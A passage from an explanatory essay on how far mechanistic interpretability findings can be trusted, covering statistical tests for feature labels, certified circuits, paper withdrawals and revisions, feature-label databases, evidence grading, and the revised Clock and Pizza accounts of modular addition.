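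The choice of 15 per cent affects what the test can detect. If the true miss rate is 15 per cent, the total typically reaches 20 after about 43 dates. If it is 8 per cent, the claim is still false, but the total tends to shrink and will probably never reach 20. A test designed to detect 8 per cent would use multipliers of 1.6 and 0.968 and need about 370 dates. A total below 20 is therefore not evidence that the miss rate is at most 5 per cent.

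A long good record can also delay detection. After 200 dates with a 5 per cent miss rate, the total is typically about 0.00004. If users then switch to text on which the feature misses 15 per cent of dates, the total takes about 190 more dates to reach 20. To react faster, a team that plans ten batches could split the initial 1 unit into ten equal stakes and start betting one at each batch. If the claim is true, the stakes still add up to at most 1 on average, so the threshold of 20 remains valid. The stake that starts when the text changes has to grow from 0.1 to 20, which takes about 75 dates.

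*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality alone does not permit researchers to change the later experiment or the betting rule partway through. Researchers can justify changing the multipliers separately, because each new one still averages at most 1 under the claim if they choose it before seeing the input it applies to. That argument does not cover switching from random dates to hand-picked failures, which would soon push the total past 20 whatever the miss rate on ordinary text.

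### Retesting on the same held-out data

Researchers who keep rewriting an explanation and retesting it on the same held-out data will tend to overestimate its accuracy.

Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a label, each correct for 80 per cent of all firings, and tests them on the same 200 firings. The scores will differ by chance. If the versions make unrelated errors, the highest score will average about 85 per cent, although the version that gets it is no better than the others. On new firings, that version will score about 80 per cent.

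Reading a label's failures and adding exceptions for them can widen the gap between its score and its accuracy on new text. If a label correctly describes 160 of 200 firings, adding specific exceptions for 30 of the 40 failures would raise its score from 80 to 95 per cent. Its accuracy on new text would stay at about 80 per cent unless the same exceptions came up again.

If a researcher writes 20 versions in advance, the Bonferroni correction works because they can count the comparisons. If each version depends on the previous results, they also have to count the versions they would have written had those results been different.

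A researcher can keep the number of possible labels small by having a colleague hold the data and reveal only whether each version of the label passes. If each new version depends only on these answers, ten rounds can involve at most 1,023 different labels, one for each possible series of earlier answers. By the standard bound, testing all 1,023 to within five percentage points takes about 2,100 inputs, compared with 740 for one label. Collecting 740 new inputs for each of ten rounds would take 7,400, but the researcher learns much less from each test when the colleague reveals only whether it passed.

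### Circuits that survive small changes to the dataset

A circuit can also depend on which examples the researchers happened to search with. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, describe a method that works with any circuit-finding algorithm and guarantees a degree of stability:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, then search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
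2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
3. Include a component if it appears in clearly more than a chosen share of runs, such as 95 per cent. Exclude it if it is absent from clearly more than that share. Otherwise, leave it undecided and out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers a limited number of edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If the deletion probability is 60 per cent, a run has a 60 per cent chance of deleting the edited example, in which case the edit makes no difference. One edit can therefore change a component's share of runs by at most 40 percentage points. A component that appears in 96 per cent of runs would still appear in a majority. Two edits could change the share by 64 points, which is too much. In general, with deletion probability p and threshold τ, the guarantee covers r edits if

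$$p^{\,r} \geq 1.5 - \tau$$

For image models, Anani and colleagues mostly used 50 images per category and a guarantee covering one edit. For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, they used 100 prompts and a guarantee covering nine edits. The certified IOI circuit needed 12.9 per cent of the model's connections to answer every held-out prompt correctly, while the circuit found by the ordinary search needed 30 per cent. On prompts with distracting additions, the figures were 48.7 and 80 per cent.

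The proof shows that a majority of runs will still favour the same decision about each component. This is slightly weaker than the paper's statement that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged", because support for a decision could drop from 96 to 56 per cent of runs. The method would then leave that component undecided, and the circuit would change.

Guarantees for many edits also require deleting most of the data. For two other language tasks, the guarantees covered 42 to 59 edits, with each prompt having a 99 per cent chance of deletion. With 100 prompts, a run keeps one on average, and more than a third of runs keep none. It is therefore unclear how much of this stability reflects the prompts, because an algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same circuit would also be perfectly stable.

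The paper's accuracy measure also doesn't show that the circuits explain the model. It tests each image circuit only on images from its own category, so a crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would get every image right. A faithful circuit would make most of the network's mistakes, but on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the full network 7 per cent.

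The method helps researchers decide when to repeat a search. If a colleague adds nine prompts to the 100 for IOI, no included component can become excluded, and no excluded component can become included. The circuit may still give the wrong answer on the new prompts, so the colleague should test it on them.

### Explanations as estimates

*Certified Circuits* examines whether a result would survive small changes to the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty. They would first specify which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. The best explanation would be the one with the lowest average error on those questions.

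Under this proposal, the input distribution is part of what researchers are explaining, so inputs from server logs require a new estimate and do not correct the one for Wikipedia.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. To catch similar errors in interpretability, the paper suggests applying the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If B random networks give k results at least as good as the real one, the p-value is

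$$\frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

In one study, probes trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using BERT's activations did much better than guessing in every layer, but in no layer did they differ significantly from probes trained on 20 random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the probes differed significantly only in the middle layers. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a single random network that matches BERT makes the result non-significant. The film-review result therefore shows that beating random guessing is weak evidence, but not that BERT's training added nothing.

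The paper also suggests a Bayesian version, in which researchers give each explanation a probability and update it as results arrive. The three labels for the date feature that fit the Wikipedia data equally well would each start at 33 per cent. Assume that a correct label's predictions are right 95 per cent of the time. The researcher then tries one line from a server log and one from a plant catalogue.

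| Label | After Wikipedia | No firing on "2026-03-14" | Firing on "12 May-flowering shrubs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 33% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Dates with the month spelled out | 33% | 49% | 5% |
| A number before a month name | 33% | 49% | 95% |

The paper recommends choosing inputs like these two, which most reduce the remaining uncertainty. But the 95 per cent probability assumes that one of the three listed labels is correct. "A number before an English month name" fits both results just as well, but it gets no probability because it wasn't on the list.

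## Recording versions, withdrawals and dependent claims

Suppose a researcher replaces the label "fires on dates" with "a number before a month name". A colleague who uses the old label to search server logs will keep missing dates until they hear about the change. They also need to know why the label changed, because an error in the Wikipedia measurements would affect different work than a failure on server logs would.

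Many interpretability papers first appear on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Authors can post a new version at any time, and the site keeps the old ones. If they withdraw a paper, the newest version becomes a notice with no paper attached, but readers can still open the earlier versions.

### A withdrawal with a four-word explanation

In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that induction heads, which copy earlier text, cause language models to sometimes get stuck repeating the same words. They reported that these heads dominate the model's logits during repetition and leave the other heads little influence, and they proposed a technique to reduce this dominance. They posted the paper on 17 May 2025 and withdrew it on 2 December. The only explanation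 on its page is "Need to be refined".

That could mean the authors wanted to make the paper clearer, in which case nobody who relied on it has to do anything. They might have found that their technique did not work, which would not affect the explanation of repetition. Or they might have found models that repeat themselves without dominant induction heads, which would undermine the explanation. Someone who cited the paper in the summer of 2025 cannot tell which of these happened.

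Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, a page from an online guide to judging claims about mechanisms, lists the induction head claims as disconfirmed and attributes the withdrawal to "methodological concerns". The withdrawal notice mentions no such concerns, and the page gives no source for them. Its writers may know something that isn't in the notice, but readers can't check. The page also defines "disconfirmed" as contradicted by evidence, but withdrawing a paper only removes the evidence it offered.

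The same page has a good list of what to report when marking a claim as disconfirmed:

- the original claim, in precise terms
- the evidence against it
- the kind of failure, which may be a wrong prediction, an artefact of the method, or a supposed component that turns out not to be separate from the rest of the model
- what remains valid
- whether the claim fails completely or only for some methods or inputs

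For the withdrawn paper, a notice like this would need only three or four sentences to cover whether induction heads still dominate the logits during repetition, whether reducing their dominance still helps, and in which models. The page's worked example on the IOI circuit shows that this is practical, since it withdraws the claim that the circuit is sufficient under resample ablation but keeps the claim for mean ablation.

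### Reasons that authors leave out

Vague notices are common in other fields too. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of critical errors. A language model classified only 2,190 of the notices, or 36 per cent, as clearly specifying the error. One of the other notices was "This paper has been withdrawn due to some mistakes".

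Readers cannot always find the error themselves. Zhang and Abernethy wanted errors detectable from the paper alone, so they excluded notices about bugs in code, unreliable data and problems revealed by new observations. New observations are especially likely to reveal problems in interpretability, where findings often fail on inputs that the authors never ran. Even for errors in the text, the best of five language models tested in mid-2025 found the error that the authors had named in only about half of the papers, with up to five guesses per paper. Newer models would probably do better, but they still could not find a counterexample in a paper that does not contain it.

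A notice may also mention other work without identifying it properly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined 26 mathematics papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known. Only 12 of the notices named the earlier work, and most of those gave an author and a publication but no arXiv identifier, so a reader has to look the work up by hand. If interpretability notices were written this way, software could not easily link a finding to the experiment that contradicts it.

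Some withdrawals are temporary. *SAFER* (Shi et al., 2025) uses SAE features to study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers posted the paper in July 2025, withdrew it in October and posted it again in January 2026. The submission history gives dates and file sizes but no explanation of what changed. Someone who checked in November would have found the paper withdrawn and might have dropped its findings for good.

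Journals have a more formal procedure, retraction, in which they publish a notice about the paper. *Retractions in Arts and Humanities* (2023) says that a retracted article's PDF and web page should both give free access to this notice. Formal retractions appear to be rare in interpretability, where authors usually correct their work through new versions, withdrawals and later posts. Their rarity is only weak evidence that the findings are sound, because much of the field's work appears on preprint servers, company websites and forums, where no journal editor is responsible for retracting it.

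### A paper that changed its title and its claim

Authors can also change a paper's claim without withdrawing the paper. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They wanted to know whether SAE features from a model with random weights would look as meaningful as those from a trained model.

The team used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. They trained SAEs on every version and sampled 100 features per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge which marked tokens in new examples activated the feature. As a control, the team ran the trained models on noise, replacing each word's input vector with new random numbers every time the word appeared.

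Labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, and both scored very differently from the control. The scores did not reflect a difference in the features themselves. Features in the random models tended to fire on one token or a handful, while features in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range, which suggests that they represent something more abstract.

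The revised paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The central comparison is the same, but the conclusion is narrower.

| | Version of January 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| What the result casts doubt on | SAEs, which may give "limited insights" into what a model has learned | Average scores for automatic labels |
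| Where the scores are similar | Across model sizes and layers | In many settings |
| Features from trained models | Many probably reflect the training text and the model's architecture, not learned computations | They may well be meaningful, and the result does not imply otherwise |

The narrower conclusion is better supported, and much of the evidence for it was already in the first version. If SAE features from trained and random models differ in how many tokens they respond to, then the SAEs capture some effect of training, and the flaw is in the scores, which don't detect it.

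Some later papers, including *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and one by Lan and colleagues, still cite the paper by its original title. The reference in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives an arXiv identifier without a version number, which leads to the newest version. A reader who follows it may find a different title and a weaker claim about SAEs than the citing authors had in mind. Adding "v1" to the identifier would prevent this.

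Neither version of the paper records its full history. Lan and colleagues point to a discussion on the social network X in which researchers defended the paper's claims, cleared up misunderstandings and shared further results, but a reader who starts from the paper would not know to look there.

### Corrections in later notes and posts

AI companies publish some of their interpretability research on their own websites and may update it there. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a note by Chris Olah revisiting *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper on how attention heads work together. The team had no way to extract features when it wrote the paper, so the note reconsiders the framework with features in mind. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. That is a reasonable way to share early ideas, but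 readers of the 2021 paper could easily miss a separate note. If they do find it, they have to decide how much weight to give an informal comment on a finished paper.

In the forum post *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) offer a better model for a correction. They say that an earlier post about how one network could hold many small circuits at once miscalculated how errors spread through networks with several layers, and that the errors blow up under the earlier framework. A reader who relied on those calculations knows to redo the work, while someone who used only the general idea can probably keep it.

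Small technical errors need recording too. SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability by openai*, a summary of OpenAI's released code and data for labelling neurons, mentions a bug in GELU, the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. The bug slightly changed the recorded activations for GPT-2. The bug probably affected few labels, but without the warning, anyone who recomputed the activations would get different numbers and might suspect their own code.

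### Competing labels in a public database

Most people who use a feature label look it up in a database such as Neuronpedia and never read a paper about it. Neuronpedia often keeps several labels for one neuron or feature. For the first neuron in GPT-2 small, it shows one label by GPT-4 Turbo, about names of people or places, and another by GPT-5, about a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. The same labelling method produced both. Neither has a score, and the page doesn't mark either as preferred or replaced.

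Keeping old labels is sensible because a newer language model does not always write a better one. But labels for the same feature can be related in different ways, and users need to know how. For one Llama 3.1 8B feature, Neuronpedia lists "article corrections" alongside a longer label about the standard wording of correction notices in scholarly articles. The second could be a more precise version of the first.

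Neuronpedia has two labels for one GPT-2 small feature. GPT-3.5 described the feature as firing on phrases about the need to correct mistakes, and GPT-4 described it as firing on the word "correct" and its variants. Only GPT-4's label predicts that the feature will fire on "Your answer is correct", so testing a few such sentences would help to choose between them. Neuronpedia could store the result next to the labels.

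Neuronpedia users have run tests like this and reported the results in comments. One tried a sentence about characters in the game *Diablo*, including "Itherael the Archangel of Fate", and found that the feature responded to "the" in the characters' titles. Such comments are useful evidence about a label, but they are free text, so a program cannot easily use them to find every label that has failed a test. Programs can also misread the label field itself. For another GPT-2 small neuron, Neuronpedia's label field contains, instead of a label, a message that there is "not enough information" because all the activations were zero.

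Neuronpedia records a good deal about how a label was produced. For an SAE feature, it can show the text collection, the passage length and the layer. It also names the method and the language model used to write each label. Neuronpedia's page for one of these methods, *oai_token-act-pair*, links to the code and describes the settings as the default prompts "from the main branch". The main branch is the working copy of the code, which developers can change at any time, so this description does not identify the prompts behind an old label. A link to a fixed version of the code would identify them.

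### Continuous review and automatic warnings

Lan and colleagues propose a website that would collect results too small for a paper, such as failed replications, extra ablations and criticisms of a single plot. They call this continuous reviewing, because researchers could add to or revise the discussion at any time after publication. One of their examples is a forum comment about a retest of the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method based on resample ablation. The researcher recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference and was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone may have settled the question since, and the website would keep their answer alongside the original comment.

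The website would also track what each claim depends on. A user would link a claim to the results behind it, such as a single plot rather than a whole paper. Other users could open each result to see what it depends on, until they reached assumptions that everyone in the discussion accepted. Researchers who disagreed about the links could copy the graph of claims and results and make their own version. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the website would mark the claims that depend on it as very dubious and alert the people following them.

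To automate this, Lan and colleagues suggest probabilistic soft logic, in which each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. If a claim C follows from A and B together, the rule linking them is satisfied when

$$C \geq A + B - 1$$

Suppose A is "the label is right on ordinary text", at 0.9, and B is "the feature fires often enough to be useful", at 0.8. Then C, "the feature can find dates", should be at least 0.7. If new inputs bring A down to 0.2, the minimum falls to 0. But a minimum of 0 means only that A and B no longer support C. Another experiment might still support it, so marking C as very dubious could be too harsh. An instruction to recheck C would be more accurate. (The proposal does treat these scores as suggestions for people to verify.)

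Lan and colleagues argue that an explanation needs auditing even if editing a model's activations makes the model behave as intended, because someone still has to define success and a benchmark may miss situations that arise in use. This is a strong argument, since an intervention that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

Another objection is that standards would restrict researchers and discourage them from taking part. The reply is that the guidelines would be minimal and need logical and empirical support, and that the community should remove any that proved arbitrary. This reply is less convincing, because researchers may disagree about what is minimal or arbitrary, and the proposal does not settle who would decide.

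The larger difficulty is getting people to do the work. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige, and they hope public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications would help. The platform is still a proposal, and they say they have not yet gathered the active users it would need.

Medicine shows that continuous updating can work. In a living systematic review, researchers keep searching for new trials and revise their conclusions as the evidence changes. The World Health Organization uses similar methods for its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs, and with each update it tells doctors which patients the advice covers. In 2020, it advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients, however ill they were. In 2022, with more trial data, it recommended the drug for severe cases but not for critical ones.

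This would be harder in interpretability. An organisation pays for the medical guideline, and drug trials often measure the same outcomes, such as deaths, so reviewers can combine their results. But two tests of one circuit may use different ablations and metrics, in which case a reviewer cannot simply average the results.

### A record for one feature

Shared reporting rules would make results easier to combine. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from 2001, when biologists published a minimum list of what to report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. A similar record for the invented date feature, number 4,112 in an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, might look like this:

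| | Version 1, March 2026 | Version 2, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fires on dates | Fires on a number before a month name |
| Status | Narrowed in September 2026 | Current |
| Scope | Originally blank; now English Wikipedia | English Wikipedia, server logs and plant catalogues |
| Model and method | GPT-2 small as OpenAI released it; SAE file with checksum; label from the 20 strongest passages | Same model and SAE; a researcher rewrote the label |
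| Probing data | 50,000 Wikipedia passages | 300 new firings from Wikipedia; 100 dates such as "2026-04-02" from new logs; 100 phrases such as "12 May-flowering shrubs" from new catalogues |
| Tests | 95 per cent of firings fall on a date; the feature fires on 93 per cent of dates | The label fits all 300 Wikipedia firings; the feature ignores 98 of the log dates and fires on 94 of the catalogue phrases |
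| Counterexamples | Silent on "2026-03-14"; fires on "12 May-flowering shrubs" | Two log dates and six catalogue phrases, each listed in full |
| What changed | Scope added; measurements unchanged | New label |
| Not tested | Text outside Wikipedia | Month names in other languages |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if the file does, so a colleague can compare checksums to confirm that they have the same SAE.

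Version 1 stays in the record with a narrower scope because its measurements are still correct for Wikipedia. Mechanistic Validity similarly treats a revised claim as a new one, so people can still cite the old claim where it holds. The tests of version 2 leave out the two inputs that prompted the revision. Listing the eight failures of version 2 individually lets the next researcher look for a pattern.

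The record also needs a list of later claims, with the part of the finding that each one uses:

| Later claim | What it relies on | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A tool finds dates in server logs | "Fires on dates" outside Wikipedia | Withdraw the claim |
| Biographies on Wikipedia contain more dates than articles on chemistry | The 95 and 93 per cent measured on Wikipedia | Keep it, but check that the rates are similar for both kinds of article |
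| Ablating the feature removes the model's information about dates | The label and a set of ablation scores | Keep the scores; repeat the ablation on dates without a month name |
| A circuit for working out people's ages needs this feature to read dates | The ablation claim | Recheck once the new ablation results are in |

If the record listed only papers that cite the feature's label, the first three claims would get the same warning, although one has to be withdrawn and another may need no change. The claim about ages might get no warning, because its paper cites the ablation result and never mentions the label. Someone following the links from one claim to the next would find that claim.

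## How far to rely on a finding that may be revised

A good record shows the current version of a finding and what contradicted earlier versions. People who want to use the finding still have to decide how much to trust it, often before anyone has tested it on the inputs they care about. One way is to grade the finding by the kinds of evidence that support it.

### Five grades of evidence

Mechanistic Validity, the online guide to judging claims about mechanisms, offers such a scheme. Its overview is dated 16 May 2026. Its pages name no author, so readers can judge it only by its reasoning. The guide's *Verdicts* defines five grades, partly modelled on medical researchers' ratings of evidence about treatments. Each grade also requires everything in the rows above it.

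| Grade | What it requires | Example in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim, a testable prediction and at least one measurement | A probe that nobody has followed up with an intervention |
| Causally suggestive | Ablating the part changes the behaviour more than ablating random parts of the same size | The IOI circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The part produces the behaviour with little else running; ablating it mostly spares unrelated behaviours; the result recurs with other prompts, ablations or random seeds | The greater-than circuit |
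| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism appears in two kinds of prompt that played no part in its discovery, or in two sizes of model | Induction heads, as a mechanism for copying |
| Validated (within scope) | The account explains every component, a new numerical prediction comes true, and tests show where the mechanism stops working | Modular addition in a small network |

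The grades depend on five kinds of validity: whether the claim describes a coherent thing (construct), whether the measurements are reliable (measurement), whether the experiments show that the component does what is claimed (internal), whether the result holds under other conditions (external), and whether the description goes further than the evidence (interpretive). The weakest of the five sets the grade, because an average would hide the weakness. For example, a circuit with excellent ablation results stays at Proposed if its measurements are unreliable.

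A claim moves up a grade only if it meets all the conditions of the next one. New evidence can also move it down. The guide's example is Miller and colleagues' finding that the IOI circuit's score depends on the ablation method.

Two labels are outside the scale. A claim is Underdetermined if several explanations fit the evidence about equally well, and Disconfirmed if the evidence contradicts it. There is no label for a narrowed finding, which would presumably keep its grade but have a smaller scope.

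The scheme rates claims that a part of a model performs a computation. The label "a number before a month name" would be rated Proposed even after 30,000 firings without an error, because none of them shows that the model uses the feature. The label would still work well for finding dates in Wikipedia, and someone who needs only a reliable correlation can use a Proposed finding within its tested scope.

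### Grading the docstring circuit

A docstring is the description that a programmer writes inside a Python function, often with one line for each of the function's arguments. In 2023, Heimersheim and Janiak described a circuit that helps a small model name the next argument. In the guide's format, a verdict on this circuit might be:

- **Grade:** Causally suggestive
- **Strongest evidence:** ablating the circuit harms the behaviour
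- **Weakest evidence:** nobody has ruled out a simpler account of what the circuit does
- **Needed for the next grade:** proof that the circuit is sufficient and that its effect is specific to this task
- **Scope:** the model and the docstring prompts that the researchers tested

The original account of the docstring circuit is variable binding, in which the model keeps track of which name belongs to which argument. The simpler account is positional copying, in which the model copies whatever name is in a certain place. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study: Docstring Circuit* grades the claim Causally suggestive, while the *Verdicts* page uses it as an example of Underdetermined. Both verdicts are reasonable if they apply to different claims, because the evidence suggests that these components matter but does not settle how they work.

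A prompt for which the two accounts predict different outputs could show which is right. Suppose a function's arguments are "load", "size", "file" and "last", and its docstring has described "load" and "file" so far. If the model copies the third name for the third line, it will write "file" again. If it tracks which arguments it has covered, it should write "size" or "last". Until someone runs such a test, a researcher can use the circuit to decide which heads to study, but shouldn't expect the model to handle arguments in an unusual order.

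Mechanistic Validity also contradicts itself elsewhere. Its *Verdicts* page grades the greater-than circuit as Mechanistically supported, but its *Case Studies* page puts it one grade lower. *The Five Validity Types* reverses the order of the Mechanistically supported and Triangulated grades, and states that no published paper has reached Validated, although *Case Studies* lists two claims at that grade. The list of missing evidence is therefore more useful than the grade.

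Lan and colleagues suggest letter grades for circuits and have built a tool in which a language model checks a written explanation against a list of required evidence. The tool might make grading more consistent, but it checks only whether the explanation includes the evidence, not whether that evidence is sound.

### Modular addition and the top grade

Modular addition keeps the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus, which is 12 for hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied small transformers that learn this task by grokking, which means that they memorise their training examples and only much later start to get new ones right. The researchers reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. The network places each number on a circle and adds the two angles, as a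 clock hand does. Its score for a candidate answer c to a + b is a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where each w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on one circle. Every term is at its maximum when c is the right answer. Later papers call this the Clock algorithm.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study: Grokking / Modular Addition* gives the finding the top grade, on the grounds that it explains every parameter and effectively rules out any alternative. The page discusses none of the four papers that follow, which had all appeared by December 2025.

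Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. When they made the attention heads weight all tokens equally, the networks learned something else, which they called the Pizza algorithm. It takes the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and every other pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The line therefore identifies the answer, unless the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The Pizza score has an extra factor that shrinks to zero in such cases:

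$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

When the team kept one circle at a time, this formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the network's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Networks with ordinary attention still seemed to use the Clock, so the result did not contradict the 2023 finding for the kind of network it described.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, identified a gap in that finding. The 2023 paper described the inputs and outputs of the network's MLP layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5*, an unexplained component moves a claim down to Triangulated, so by the guide's own rule, it should not have given the finding its top grade.

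Yip and colleagues filled the gap for Pizza networks by showing that each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve, and that the layer adds the rectangles up. They also found that the Clock formula explains 98 per cent of the variation in their Pizza network's full output, while the Pizza formula explains 86 per cent. Smaller waves at twice the main frequency make up for the Pizza's weakness on opposite numbers. A formula can therefore fit a network's output well even when the network uses a different algorithm.

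*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The paper models this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each circle narrows down the possible answers in a similar but less exact way, and the right answer is the one that fits all the circles.

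Later that year, an overlapping team compared hundreds of networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They found the Pizza's midpoints in both kinds of network, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock, and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their networks used a modulus of 59 and the original used 113, so their result is strong evidence about similar networks but doesn't directly test the original.

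The circles themselves have held up well. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) again found a few dominant frequencies in a transformer and two simpler networks, each trained once with a modulus of 97.

Even the limit that the guide sets on the finding, that the mechanism fails on multiplication, is open to question. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that transformers trained on modular multiplication learn the same kind of algorithm, once the numbers are reordered. With a modulus of 7, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network that has learned only addition will still fail at multiplication, but that failure hardly tests the explanation.

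A single grade hides how differently the parts of the 2023 finding have fared:

| Claim | Where the evidence leaves it |
|---|---|
| The network places numbers on circles at a few frequencies | Triangulated |
| It combines them by adding angles | Underdetermined for the original network; probably false for similar ones |
| The 2023 account explains every parameter | Disconfirmed |

New inputs caused none of these revisions. With a modulus of 113 there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, and a researcher can run the network on all of them. The change in explanation therefore didn't affect anyone who relied on the network's answers, but anyone who used the earlier explanation to predict how other networks would work could have been badly wrong.

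### Stating what the evidence can support

Joshi and colleagues want authors to match each claim to one of three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusal, the levels are:

- **Association:** certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
- **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt where a jailbreak worked, a particular change would have made the model refuse.

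Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next, and different uses of a finding need different levels. An association is enough for a monitor that flags likely refusals. A developer who edits activations to make a model refuse more often needs evidence from an intervention, and an investigator who wants to know what would have prevented one incident needs counterfactual evidence.

What researchers can learn also depends on what they can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, two of the labels for the date feature looked equally good until a researcher tested them on a plant catalogue.

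In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask authors to state what must be true for an experiment to single out the cause they name. They audited ten papers, including the original IOI circuit paper. For that circuit, a disclosure might read: "We assume that replacing other heads' outputs with averages leaves the circuit working as it normally does." Nainani and colleagues later found that this assumption fails when the recipient's name appears twice. A reader who had seen the assumption would have known to check it on such prompts.

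Disclosing a finding's assumptions takes little effort, but authors can copy a standard list without testing any of them, and they can't disclose an assumption they haven't noticed. Disclosure is still worth asking for, because each stated assumption gives later users something specific to watch.

### Whether findings last

Critics of interpretability have good reasons to doubt that its findings last. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often test a method on hand-picked examples or narrow data, and often fail to compare it with simple alternatives such as random activations. Several well-known findings have also needed substantial revision, including the IOI algorithm and now the Clock.

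A list of revised findings does not give a failure rate, because researchers are more likely to retest findings that are famous or look doubtful. Revisions also tend to preserve part of the original finding. For example, the 26 IOI heads and the circles in modular addition survived, but the general explanations of what they do did not. The revisions so far therefore give more reason to doubt a neat summary than to doubt the measurements behind it.

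Another view is that practical success is enough evidence to rely on a finding. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers try to improve measurable results instead of explaining the model. They acknowledge some impressive successes, such as helping grandmasters improve with chess concepts extracted from a model. If a method works, its users may not care whether the explanation is right.

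This is a good argument for continuing to use a method where it has worked, but a poor one for using it elsewhere. Google's attention probe, for example, missed 88 per cent of attacks in very long prompts. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about probes that predict a property accurately but fail to control it when researchers push the model along the probe's direction. A correct explanation is most useful for predicting when a method that worked in one setting will work in another.

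Formal proofs cover every input, so they can remove the dependence on test inputs. So far they work only for small networks, and the guarantees can be loose. Yip and colleagues calculated the error of their account of the MLP layer by running every input, and found it was 3 to 5 per cent. Without running every input, they could prove from the weights only that the error was at most 48 to 70 per cent. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) takes a more modest approach. It sets formal requirements for an explanation and measures how far the explanation falls short of each, so that a user can decide whether the shortfall matters.

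A general mechanism may also justify trust beyond the tested cases. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that handles many kinds of addition, and argues that it gives grounds to expect right answers on new sums. This argument holds only if the model still uses that circuit on the new sums and the circuit still controls the output. Unfamiliar wording could break either condition, so finding the circuit does not replace testing on new inputs.

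Defenders of the field can point to how the modular addition dispute ended. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* concludes that interpretability "may be less brittle than feared", because networks with different designs turned out to share one solution. Whether this supports their case depends on whether an explanation has survived if researchers had to make it more general. An account that covers both Clock and Pizza is less specific about any one network than either was, but it can still be tested. McCracken and colleagues used it to predict that the number of circles would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and their results matched.

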